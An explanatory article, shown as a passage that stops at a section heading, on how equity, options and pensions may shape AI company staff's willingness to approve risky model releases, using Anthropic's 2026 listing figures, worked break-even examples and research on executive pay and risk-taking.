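# Do financial stakes in AI companies make their staff more willing to accept risky deployments?

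## What do people at AI companies stand to gain or lose from a release?

The people who judge whether a new AI model is safe to release usually own part of the company that would sell it. They gain money if the release succeeds and may lose money if it is cancelled, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no part of the company.

The few companies that build the most capable AI models include Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet (through Google DeepMind), Meta and SpaceX (through SpaceXAI). Before a release, employees called risk evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for a tendency to act against instructions. Based on their findings, the company can delay the launch, limit it to selected customers or stop it. Most risk evaluators, like the engineers and salespeople they work alongside, have pay that depends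 heavily on equity, meaning ownership in the company.

### The forms of pay

The simplest kind of equity is a share. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each. At that price, someone with 10,000 shares held stock worth $830,000, and each $1 change in the price changed that value by $10,000.

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today, called the exercise price. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* gives the example of an option with a $10 exercise price on a share worth $50, which gains the holder $40 before tax. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the holder a free share once certain conditions are met.

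Employees usually have to stay at a company for a set time to earn their equity, a process called vesting. Many technology companies spread vesting over four years, and employees earn no shares until the end of the first year. In SmartAsset's example of a 20,000-share award, an employee who leaves after 11 months gets nothing, one who leaves after 12 months keeps 5,000 shares, and one who leaves after two years keeps 10,000.

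Shares in a private company are hard to sell, but staff can sell some of them in a tender offer, an organised sale that usually has limits. In 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. An employee with $5 million of shares could therefore sell $1 million, while one with $50 million could sell only $2 million.

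After a company lists on a stock exchange, insiders cannot sell their shares until a lock-up period ends. Boston 25 News' *A glossary to help understand what happens in an initial public offering* gives the typical length as 90 or 180 days. If the share price halves in the third month of a 180-day lock-up, an employee who held $1 million of shares will have had no chance to sell at the higher price.

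A bonus is cash for meeting a target. An engineer with a $200,000 salary and a 15% bonus gets $30,000, but if the target is a launch date, the engineer can lose all of it when the launch is delayed. Deferred pay, such as a company pension, is a fixed sum that the company owes the employee later. The employee may lose it if the company fails.

The company's fortunes affect the value of each form very differently. The table shows what each holding would be worth if the share price started at $83 and then halved or doubled, or if the company collapsed.

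| Holding | At $83 | At $41.50 | At $166 | Company fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 shares | $830,000 | $415,000 | $1,660,000 | $0 |
| 10,000 options, exercise price $2.91 | $800,900 | $385,900 | $1,630,900 | $0 |
| 10,000 options, exercise price $80 | $30,000 | $0 | $860,000 | $0 |
| Pension of $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Little or nothing |

An option with a very low exercise price behaves almost exactly like a share. Someone holding a recent option, with an exercise price close to the market price, has little to lose and a great deal to gain. The pension pays the same amount unless the company fails, so its owner has a financial reason to want the company to survive, but not to want it to do better than that.

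AI companies seem to offer almost nothing like a company pension. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* breaks down the $17.96 million that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received in 2025, and the only retirement item is a $14,000 contribution to a 401(k), an individual savings account held outside the company that would survive the company's failure. Salary, restricted stock units, options, security, flights and a share buyback make up the rest, so the total includes no company pension. Less public information is available about ordinary staff and other companies, though traditional pensions have long been rare in American technology firms.

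Unvested equity gives employees some of the same incentives as a pension. They forfeit it if they leave, and in effect lose it if the company collapses, so they have reason to stay and to want the company to survive. Unlike a pension, unvested equity also rises in value with the share price, without limit, which gives employees a shareholder's reason to want growth.

Senior executives have some protection against losing their unvested equity. Anthropic's co-founders and its finance chief, Krishna Rao, have severance agreements under which some of their equity vests early if they lose their jobs in specified circumstances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*.

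### Anthropic's staff after the listing

Anthropic's stock market filing, made public in October 2026, is the best evidence on what the staff of a leading AI company own. It gives totals but no individual fortunes, and the press has often confused the two.

A Reuters report carried by VCCircle gives the filing's figures. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. Holders of its options had paper gains of $119 billion, at an average exercise price of $2.91. About $73 billion of that had vested, and holders would lose the remaining $46 billion or so if they left. Options granted through 2023 and still outstanding at the end of that year had an average exercise price of 52 cents, so the earliest hires gained most per option, whatever their job.

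The total for staff is an outside calculation. CNBC took share counts from the filings, priced them at $83 and arrived at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million per worker, as International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* relates. (If that total includes the seven co-founders, whose shares came to something like $140 billion, the average for everyone else would be nearer $18 million.)

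Figures for how much individuals hold are modelled estimates. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million, about 2,800 hold more than $10 million and about 600 hold more than $100 million. The research firm Sacra puts only 2,800 current and former employees above $1 million, partly because it counts only vested equity. Reuters could verify neither estimate. The median employee holds a little over $10 million by Hill's estimate and far less by Sacra's, though still a large sum compared with a salary.

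Each of Anthropic's founders has between 232 and 245 million shares, according to Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026). At $83 a share, each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion.

Anthropic's lock-up is looser than most for staff and tighter for founders. Employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results early in 2027. Most must sell the rest through trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, in many cases with a 60-day wait before the first sale, as Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains. The founders must generally wait up to a year, though up to 29% of their holdings can be released around May 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The lock-up did not cover sales within the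 offering. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each sold shares worth over $280 million to the underwriters, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports. That was about 1.4% of each one's holdings.

Nearly everyone at Anthropic remains exposed to the share price, which has swung sharply. It opened at $111.50 on November 19 and fell below $83 on November 24, amid a wider slump in technology shares. It fell to $73.85 the next day, then rose to a record $122.18 on December 3, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. A holding worth $10 million at the offer price was worth $8.9 million at the low and $14.7 million eight days later.

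### OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX

OpenAI is still private, so its staff depend on tender offers to sell their shares. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, which together made up about a third of the total. OpenAI later used its own funds to buy back roughly $7 billion more from staff. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) gives the company's valuation as $157 billion at the November 2024 sale, $500 billion at the October 2025 sale and $852 billion at the latest one. Staff who held shares from the first of these sales to the last gained a lot by waiting. OpenAI's staff have already taken out a good deal of cash, but these figures don't cover how much equity they still hold.

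OpenAI's leaders have very different financial stakes in the company. Its president, Greg Brockman, has a stake valued at nearly $30 billion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has no direct stake and a salary of about $76,000, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake*, and now says he should have taken equity. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he will put OpenAI's mission ahead of its share price, and that if the price drops, "then it falls". This is easier for Altman to say than for most of his senior colleagues, who have shares.

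Google and Meta pay staff partly in restricted stock units of the listed parent company. Neither publishes how much stock the people who build or test its models hold, but executive pay figures show how much of the money is in equity. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, received $10.9 million in 2025 by the standard measure, most of it for personal security, and $213.9 million by a measure that includes the changing value of unvested shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. Because both companies earn most of their revenue from advertising, a Google DeepMind researcher who delays a model's release puts a much smaller fraction of the share price at risk than a researcher at Anthropic, which sells little besides its models.

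SpaceX is similarly diversified, with its rockets and satellites. Its listing in June 2026 made millionaires of about 4,400 of its 22,000 workers, according to Mint. The clearest case of executive pay tied to market value is Musk's award of restricted shares with extra voting power, which he will receive if SpaceX reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and puts a million people on Mars. Anthropic's board granted its executives some equity that would vest only if the company's stock market listing went ahead, which gave them a direct interest in avoiding anything that might stop the listing.

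### Who decides on a release

In practice, executives decide whether to release a model, on the advice of the people who tested it. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had delayed its next model.

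NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, and that the founders effectively control the choice of the other three. Under a policy adopted in September 2026, outside directors will get $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, Financial Express reports in a companion article on executive pay. Founders and employees have the most money at stake in a dispute over whether to hold back a model, and Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that they could ally against the trust in such a dispute and neutralise its control.

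Safety staff appear to get the same kind of pay as everyone else. Anthropic offered equity even to administrative assistants, describing it as a "major component" of total pay in a 2024 advertisement for a job managing calendars and expenses. Risk evaluators probably get equity too, but how their stakes compare with engineers' is unknown because the filing does not break awards down by team. Some safety staff also used to build models. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company has moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. Unless Anthropic rewrote their contracts, those who moved kept the equity they had earned as builders.

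### From a delay to a holder's wealth

A delayed release affects revenue first, because customers who would have paid for the new model wait, stay on the old one or go to a competitor. Revenue can also suffer when a model is released but sells poorly, as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 did. The company's revenue growth stalled in the last quarter of 2026, largely because of the model's weak debut, and annualised revenue ended November at $50 billion, about 20% below the internal target, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. OpenAI had meanwhile cut the valuation it was seeking from investors from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, though a nervous market probably contributed to that too. A fall of that size would take about $1.1 million off a stake worth $10 million at the higher valuation.

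Because investors value a company at a multiple of its sales, losing revenue can reduce its value by much more than the revenue itself. In late November the market valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 40 times its sales over the previous year. Suppose a delay costs the company $350 million, roughly 1% of those sales. If customers wait and then buy, the loss happens once, and an employee with $10 million of equity loses a little over $2,000. If those customers leave for good and investors still pay 40 times sales, the company loses $14 billion in value and the same employee loses more than $90,000. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they suggest that staff stand to lose more from customers switching permanently to a rival than from a temporary loss of sales. In a related point, Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school told NPR that Anthropic felt it was ahead when it held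 back its Mythos model for several months earlier in 2026.

Cancelling a release would probably cost more than delaying it, since no later sales would make up for the loss and investors might expect the next model to have the same trouble. A harmful release can also lower the share price through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, so financial stakes can also give staff a reason not to launch.

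Anthropic's shares rose in the one clear test of a delay since its listing. They opened about 7% higher after Amodei announced that training of the next model would start at least six weeks late, to allow time for security and alignment work. This is weak evidence that the market rewards caution, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated all weekend. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Surged This Week* (2026) attributes the week's 31.7% gain to encryption research and favourable analyst coverage, and doesn't mention the delay. The episode does show that a safety delay need not visibly cost shareholders money, at least when good news arrives at the same time.

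Finally, the cash a holder receives depends on when they can sell. At a private company, the price may stay the same for months. OpenAI's latest buyback used the valuation from its March funding round, so a setback in between cost the sellers nothing. Anthropic's price changes daily, but its selling dates are fixed. A risk evaluator who learns that a model has failed its tests cannot sell before the announcement, because insider-trading law forbids it and, for most staff, the trading plans will soon rule it out in practice. The next large selling date for employees follows the annual results, which one market strategist expects in January. Anthropic has said it may extend its pause if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

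## Why might a financial stake make someone accept more risk, or less?

A financial stake can make its holder more or less willing to accept risk, depending on how much the stake pays if a release goes wrong and what else the holder owns. An example with invented numbers shows both effects.

Suppose a company is worth 95 if it delays a new model. If it releases the model now, the company is worth 120 if the release succeeds and nothing if it fails, which happens with probability p. Each kind of holder has a break-even risk, the value of p at which releasing and delaying are equally attractive. The holder does better from a release when p is below that value, so a holder with a higher break-even risk will accept a riskier release.

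### Shares and options

A risk-neutral shareholder cares only about the average outcome. A release is worth 120 × (1 − p) on average and a delay is worth 95, so this shareholder prefers to release if p is below 25/120, or 20.8%.

An option with an exercise price of 100 is worthless after a delay. It pays 20 if a release succeeds, and the holder loses nothing if the release fails, so the holder prefers to release whenever the probability of failure is below 100%.

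With an exercise price of 3, the option pays 92 after a delay and 117 after a successful release. The break-even risk is 25/117, or 21.4%, almost the same as for a share. Most options held by Anthropic's staff probably also have exercise prices far below the value of the shares.

| Holding | After a delay | After a successful release | After a failure | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 95 | 120 | 0 | 20.8% |
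| Option, exercise price 3 | 92 | 117 | 0 | 21.4% |
| Option, exercise price 60 | 35 | 60 | 0 | 41.7% |
| Option, exercise price 80 | 15 | 40 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Option, exercise price 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

The result for the last option depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the option is about to expire. Executives' options usually last ten years, so the share price could still pass 100 after a delay. If that chance is worth 10 to the holder today, the break-even risk falls to 50%.

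The other is that delay is expensive. If the company would be worth 119 after a delay, the same option pays 19 if the company waits and 20 if it releases successfully, so its holder should refuse any risk above 5%. The shareholder's break-even risk also falls, to 1/120, or 0.8%. Almost everyone becomes cautious when a delay costs the company little, which is one reason it matters whether customers wait for a late model or leave for a competitor.

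The example also assumes that a failed release destroys the company. If failure instead left the company worth 60, the shareholder would accept up to a 41.7% chance of failure.

### Losses that fall on other people

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in a study of conflicts between owners, managers and lenders, pointed out that this shifts risk to others rather than removing it. They imagined an entrepreneur who invests $10,000 and borrows $100 million. The entrepreneur would be drawn to ventures with a small chance of a very large payoff, because success would make the entrepreneur rich, while the lenders would bear nearly all the losses from failure.

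If the company in the example owes lenders 60, its shareholders keep 35 after a delay and 60 after a successful release, so they accept a risk of up to 41.7%, twice as much as without the debt. These figures match those for the option with an exercise price of 60 because, as Jensen and Meckling noted, shareholders in an indebted company in effect hold an option to buy it from the lenders by repaying the debt. Bebchuk and Spamann (2010) similarly argue in *Regulating Bankers' Pay* that paying bank executives in shares gives them a heavily leveraged bet, in which they share the gains and others bear part of the losses.

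Lenders who expect the owner to gamble can protect themselves by lending less, charging more or writing limits into the contract, so the owner bears the cost of the expected risk-taking. But someone harmed by an AI system may never have dealt with the company, and so had no chance to set terms.

The law can make a company pay for harm after it happens, but only up to what the company has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. In one of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, and might spend too little on making it safe, because the company can't lose more than its $100 million.

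Now suppose that a failed release costs outsiders 5,000. The shareholder's calculation doesn't change, because a failure already leaves the company worth nothing, so a court could take no more from it. For society as a whole, the release is worth 120 × (1 − p) − 5,000p, which exceeds 95 only if p is below 25/5,120, or 0.49%. At any risk between 0.49% and 20.8%, the release on average benefits the owners but leaves society as a whole worse off.

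This result depends on the size of the outside harm. If the harm were 10 instead of 5,000, society's break-even risk would be 19.2%, and the owners' choice would nearly always be the right one. A harm of 5,000 is 50 times the value of a company worth 100. For Anthropic, at its late-November value of $1.5 trillion, that would be about $75 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year. The gap between society's 0.49% and the owners' 20.8% therefore applies to catastrophes. A rich company could pay for a data leak or a few bad lawsuits, so its owners would have good reason to avoid them.

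Society's break-even risk of 0.49% also leaves out any benefit to customers beyond what they pay. If a successful release gave them an extra benefit of 100, society's break-even risk would rise to 2.4%, still far below the shareholder's.

Shavell found that the form of liability also matters. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing for accidents. Taking care costs less than paying a ruinous claim, so companies do it at lower levels of wealth than under a rule that makes them pay for every accident. But because a careful company doesn't pay for the harm that remains, it may still take on too much dangerous activity. Insurance would help if insurers could check how careful the company was, but companies buy too little of it because part of the premium covers losses they would never have had to pay. In Shavell's example of a person with $30,000, that part is seven-tenths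 of the premium for full cover.

Owners can neglect safety even when their company is in no danger of bankruptcy. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to competing businesses, which bear the cost of its everyday errors, such as bad advice to customers. The seller may spend too little on safety because it receives only part of the benefit. Tsoy excludes catastrophes, so the result applies only to everyday errors.

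People at AI companies often reply that waiting is dangerous too. The example assumed that a delay is perfectly safe, but much of the theoretical work does not. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, distinguishes between the risk from each increase in ability and the risk that builds up month by month while a capable model is in use. Slower development adds to the monthly risk, but it also gives safety research more time.

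Suppose that delaying leaves a 5% chance that a rival causes the same harm of 5,000, and that releasing first removes this chance. If nothing else changes, society's break-even risk rises from 0.49% to 5.4%, because waiting carries an expected harm of 250. The result depends almost entirely on how likely the rival's disaster is and whether an early release would prevent it. Both are hard to estimate, and the people estimating them usually own shares.

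### Wealth concentrated in one company

Risk neutrality is a poor description of an employee who has nearly all their wealth in one company, though it is a fair description of a pension fund with small stakes in a thousand companies.

Economists describe caution about money with a utility function, which translates wealth into well-being. In the logarithmic version, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount, so going from $1 million to $2 million is as good as going from $10 million to $20 million. Imagine an employee with this utility function, $1 million in savings and $10 million of stock, valued at a company worth of 100. A delay leaves the employee with $10.5 million in all, a successful release with $13 million and a failure with $1 million. In millions, the employee prefers a release if:

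(1 − p) × ln 13 + p × ln 1 > ln 10.5

Since ln 1 is zero, this gives p < 1 − 2.351/2.565, or 8.3%. The risk-neutral shareholder would have accepted a risk two and a half times as high.

The break-even risk depends heavily on the employee's other wealth. It would be 4.8% with only $100,000 in savings and 15.3% with $10 million. Letting staff sell shares may therefore make them more willing to accept risk. If the employee sells half the stock for $5 million before the decision and keeps the cash, the break-even risk rises from 8.3% to 15.9%, because a failure would no longer ruin them. But the sale also halves what they would gain from a release, so they have less reason to push for one.

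Even at 8.3%, the employee accepts 17 times as much risk as society would. The employee's caution comes from fear of losing the stock, and it would be just as strong if the failure hurt nobody else.

This caution is a problem for shareholders. *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?*, published in the Review of Finance, explains that chief executives without the right incentives take too little risk, because investors can spread their money over many companies and the executive can't. Options were meant to correct this, but they do so less reliably than the table above suggests.

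Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, worked out how much risk a risk-averse manager should take when paid with an option on the assets they manage. As the assets' value approaches zero, the manager should increase risk without limit. In other conditions, the manager may take less risk than they would with their own money, and giving them more options leads them to reduce risk.

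In the running example, the employee accepts less risk as the number of options grows. The employee has logarithmic utility, $1 million in savings, and options with an exercise price of 60 that would pay $350,000 after a delay and $600,000 after a successful release. The break-even risk is 36%, but it falls to 23% with ten times as many options and 13% with a hundred times as many. The largest holding is most of what the employee owns, so losing it would do far more harm than losing the small one. The options protect against losses below the exercise price, but that matters little to someone who could lose $35 million above it.

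Stephen Ross, a financial economist, generalised the point in 2004 by proving that no pay scheme makes every risk-averse person more willing to take risks. An option rewards large swings in price, but it also exposes its holder to more of each swing. It also makes the holder richer, and people differ in how wealth changes their willingness to take risks, so the total effect can go either way. Billings (2019), in *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?*, adds that employees can't sell their options or easily hedge them, which leaves them even less diversified.

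Stock options can make a manager less willing to take risks if they rise far in value before the manager may exercise them. Brisley (2004), in *Executive Stock Options*, considers a manager who must choose between leaving the company as it is and a project that would raise its value on average but might lower it. A manager with enough of these unvested options turns the project down. New options granted near the current share price would make the manager willing to take risks again, but the further the old options have risen, the more new ones the company has to grant. Brisley instead proposes letting more options vest as the share price rises, so that managers can cash in the ones that have made them cautious.

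Many early Anthropic employees are close to Brisley's case, because they hold options with low exercise prices that have not all vested. The theory suggests that they should be wary of anything that could ruin the company. According to *Executive Stock Options, Differential Risk-Taking Incentives, and Firm Value*, options push risk-averse chief executives more towards risks shared with the whole market, which they can hedge, than towards risks specific to their own company. This is a further reason to expect caution about a doubtful release, because the risk of a model failing is mostly specific to the company.

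### Deferred pay

Someone owed a fixed pension by the company gains nothing from the release but could lose the pension, so they should oppose it at any p above zero.

This too assumes that waiting is safe, but delay can also threaten the company's survival. If a delayed company has a 5% chance of collapsing because a competitor overtakes it, the pensioner should prefer a release whenever p is below 5%.

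*Inside Debt* (Edmans and Liu, 2011) explains why a pension may work better than a bonus that is lost in bankruptcy. A manager who is owed a pension is a creditor and recovers part of whatever is left in a bankruptcy, so they care about how bad a failure would be as well as how likely it is. Edmans and Liu still think that most managers should hold more equity than debt, because a fixed claim gives them little reason to work hard at raising the company's value.

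Real deferred pay is often less fixed than this. According to *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts*, ordinary staff pensions have some funding and security, and executives can move other deferred pay into company shares or withdraw it before they retire. A pension held safely in a separate fund gives an employee no financial reason to oppose a risky release, while deferred pay held in company shares gives them a shareholder's reasons to support it.

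Deferred pay also has to be very large to outweigh equity. If a risk-neutral employee with $10 million of stock also has a $5 million pension that they would lose in a failure, their break-even risk falls from 20.8% to 14.7%. To bring it down to society's 0.49%, the pension would have to be $500 million. That is 50 times the value of the stock, because the harm to outsiders is 50 times the value of the company.

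### When failure could kill the holder

Some of the failures that worry AI researchers would kill people, possibly everyone, including shareholders. Whether this danger is enough to make a shareholder favour caution depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (a 2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024), Jones considers how much risk humanity as a whole should accept for economic gain. If each year of using powerful AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction, society should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the ratio of 10% to 1%. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six, so under these assumptions society should continue for now.

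With logarithmic utility, the ratio rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold for the ratio to rise from six to ten. That takes 40 years and brings a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. Economists measure the strength of risk aversion with a coefficient, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At a γ of 2, the ratio reaches ten after consumption has grown by 57%. That takes four and a half years, and the accepted risk of extinction is 4%. At a γ of 3, the accepted risk is about 2%.

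The difference arises because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1, but not when γ is 1. When there is a ceiling, someone who already lives well can gain only a little from any amount of extra money, but can still lose everything by dying.

A second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk taken at the start. The table shows the largest extinction risk that Jones finds worth taking.

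| Risk aversion (γ) | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column is the main exception to the case for caution. Longer life doesn't lose its value the way a bigger house does, so a person who believes AI will cure cancer and heart disease could reasonably accept a large chance of dying from it. This belief may influence some people at AI companies more than their equity does.

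Jones's results also depend heavily on the assumed danger. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of benefit to risk is five. That is below the threshold of six, so society should stop immediately at any of these levels of risk aversion.

The same utility functions also apply to the employee with $10 million of stock. Suppose this employee would spend $400,000 a year after a delay, ten times Jones's average, and proportionately more after a successful release. With logarithmic utility, and death counted as zero, a year of life is worth 6 + ln 10, or 8.30, after a delay and 8.52 after a success. The gain is 0.21, so the break-even risk is 0.21/8.52, or 2.5%.

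| Risk aversion (γ) | Break-even risk if failure leaves $1 million | Break-even risk if failure kills the holder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Fear of death therefore restrains the holder much more than fear of losing money. But the holder's choice would still differ from society's. In Jones's model, everyone shares both the growth and the danger, so the number of people cancels out of the calculation. When a company releases an AI system, its owners take most of the profit, but everyone shares the danger. A disaster that kills the holder would probably kill many other people too, and their deaths add to society's loss but not to the holder's.

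Competition from a rival weakens the restraint further. If the holder thinks that delaying a release leaves a 5% chance of dying from the rival's model, and that releasing first would prevent this, the break-even risk with logarithmic utility rises from 2.5% to 7.4%.

American regulators generally value a life at about $10 million (Stanford GSB, 2026). The figure comes from people's choices about tiny risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the figure to a 1% risk and gets $100,000 per person, which is already more than a year of economic output per person.

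Applying the same price to larger risks gives absurd answers. It implies that someone would accept certain death for $10 million, and that the employee should accept a 25% chance of dying for the $2.5 million that a successful release would add to their stock.

The price of a small risk is a marginal rate, which changes as the risk grows. People can't pay more than they own to avoid a risk, but the payment they would demand for accepting one rises faster and faster, because each extra dollar is worth less to them and they can enjoy it only if they live. At a γ of 2, an average person in Jones's model would want about 6% more consumption for life in return for a 1% risk of death, which is close to what the standard price suggests. For a 10% risk, they would want three times their present consumption. Above 14.3%, or one chance in seven, no sum would be enough.

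### A founder, a new hire and a risk evaluator

**A founder** has the most to lose. If Dario Amodei owned nothing but his $20 billion of Anthropic stock and the $280 million from his sale in the offering, his break-even risk would be 5.2% under logarithmic utility, lower than for the employee with $10 million of stock. At a γ of 2, it would be 0.3%. But Jones (2025) raises the possibility, in a set of slides, that entrepreneurs are not very risk averse, and a founder who cared only about the average outcome would accept a risk of up to 20.8%.

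That range is too wide to be a very useful prediction. The formulas also treat a fall from $20 billion to $280 million as a catastrophe, though someone with $280 million can still buy almost anything. If a founder sees such a loss as bearable for that reason, money may matter less to the decision than reputation, control of the company or a belief about what AI will do for the world.

**A new hire** with recent options should be the most willing of the three to accept risk, particularly if a delay would push the share price permanently below the exercise price. A new hire paid in restricted stock units is more like a shareholder, but usually has a small stake compared to future earnings. With $1 million of stock and $3 million in other wealth, including future salary, the break-even risk is 18.2% under logarithmic utility. The new hire also has the least say over what the company releases.

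A risk evaluator who joined early and has $10 million of low-priced options should behave much like the employee in the example, and much like an engineer with the same holding. If the evaluator finds a 2% chance of failure, delaying would leave the stock worth $9.5 million, while releasing would make it worth $11.76 million on average. The evaluator would then have a financial reason to prefer release, even with the caution that comes from having most of one's wealth in one place, although the possible harm to outsiders justifies a delay. If the evaluator finds a 10% chance instead, their financial interest also favours a delay. Since the evaluator can't sell before the news comes out, they can protect the money only by blocking the release.

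## What happened when executives' options, shares and pensions changed?

In theory, options can make executives bolder or more cautious, while company pensions should make them more cautious. Economists have tested these ideas mainly on the chief executives of American listed companies, because the law makes their pay public. Most of the better studies find that extra options lead chief executives to take somewhat more financial risk, while chief executives with large pensions seem to take less. But much of the extra risk comes from borrowing, which has little to do with product safety.

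### Why a correlation proves little

*Swinging for the fences* found that chief executives who were given many options invested more heavily and that their companies had more extreme results, with more big losses than big gains. The options may have caused this, but the same pattern could appear even if they had no effect.

Companies that pay executives in options can be riskier than others even if the options don't change what the executives do. A biotechnology company, for example, would be risky whoever ran it. Its board might offer the chief executive options because it has little cash for salaries and wants someone who will bet on unproven drugs, while a water utility offers a salary and a pension. People also choose where to work, and a person who likes taking risks is more likely to take the job with the options.

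Boards adjust executives' pay when a company's risk changes. Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, studied companies whose workers had handled a chemical that the US government later listed as a cause of cancer. The listing exposed the companies to lawsuits and new regulation, and boards responded by giving chief executives new awards that depended less on the share price and its volatility. The chief executives also reduced their own exposure by cashing in about $2 million more of options in the year of the listing than those at similar companies. A researcher who compared the companies some years later would have found weaker option incentives at the riskier ones, and might have wrongly concluded that options make companies safer.

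To show that pay affects risk-taking, a researcher needs a case where pay changed for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects, or where the company faced an unexpected danger.

Most of this research measures risk by volatility, the standard deviation of a share's returns over a year. If a share has a volatility of 30%, its annual return will be within 30 percentage points of its average in about two years out of three. Researchers describe an executive's holdings by their delta, the amount they gain when the share price rises by 1%, and their vega, the amount they gain when volatility rises by one percentage point. Ordinary shares have a delta but almost no vega, while options have both. A high vega gives any executive a reason to seek risk, but a high delta gives cautious executives a reason to avoid it.

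### Options that arrived on schedule

Many companies used to plan their option grants several years at a time. In *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, Shue and Townsend (2017) used these plans as a natural experiment, with data on the chief executives of about 1,500 large American companies from 1992 to 2010.

Some companies give their chief executive options of the same dollar value each year for a cycle, usually of two years, and then raise the value when the next cycle starts. Shue and Townsend used the dates of earlier cycles to predict when new ones would start. If cycles started in 1990 and 1992, for example, the next should start in 1994. Grants rose by about 15% more in these predicted starting years than in other years. Different companies' cycles start at different times, so an extra jump in risk at the start of a cycle probably comes from the options. Shue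 and Townsend didn't use the actual dates because a chief executive might negotiate an early rise when the company's prospects change, so those dates could partly reflect the prospects.

Other companies fixed the number of options instead of their value. In one of Shue and Townsend's examples, a chief executive gets 28,128 options a year, worth $1 million when the share price is $100. If the price rises to $120, the next grant is worth $1.2 million, while a chief executive on a fixed-value plan still gets $1 million. An industry-wide boom, which neither executive controls, therefore gives the one on the fixed-number plan a larger increase.

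The two methods produced similar results. When the value of new options rose by 10%, the volatility of the company's shares rose by 2.8% to 4.2%. At the median company, that would raise volatility from 29% to about 30%. Volatility did not rise in predicted starting years when the grant did not grow, which makes it less likely that some other event on the same timetable caused the change.

About 45% of the added volatility came from borrowing. Suppose a company owns assets worth 100 and has no debt. If the assets lose 10, its shareholders lose 10%. If the company first borrows 50 and pays it out to the shareholders, their shares are worth 50, and the same loss reduces them to 40, a fall of 20%. The shares are now twice as volatile, although the company makes the same products in the same way.

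Shue and Townsend found no clear change in investment. Their estimates for research spending and acquisitions were positive but too imprecise to rely on. Borrowing explains only part of the added volatility. The rest may reflect riskier projects, which are hard to detect in a company's accounts, but nobody has shown that it does.

Gormley and colleagues criticised an earlier version of Shue and Townsend's study for assuming that boards choose the type and length of a plan without thinking about the consequences for risk. The objection has some force, but it would require boards to foresee at the start of one cycle how risky the company would be at the start of the next, which seems unlikely as a general explanation. A bigger limitation is that the study covers moderate increases in pay, mostly of 10% to 15%. Shue and Townsend warn that a very large grant could make a cautious executive take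 less risk.

### The accounting change of 2005

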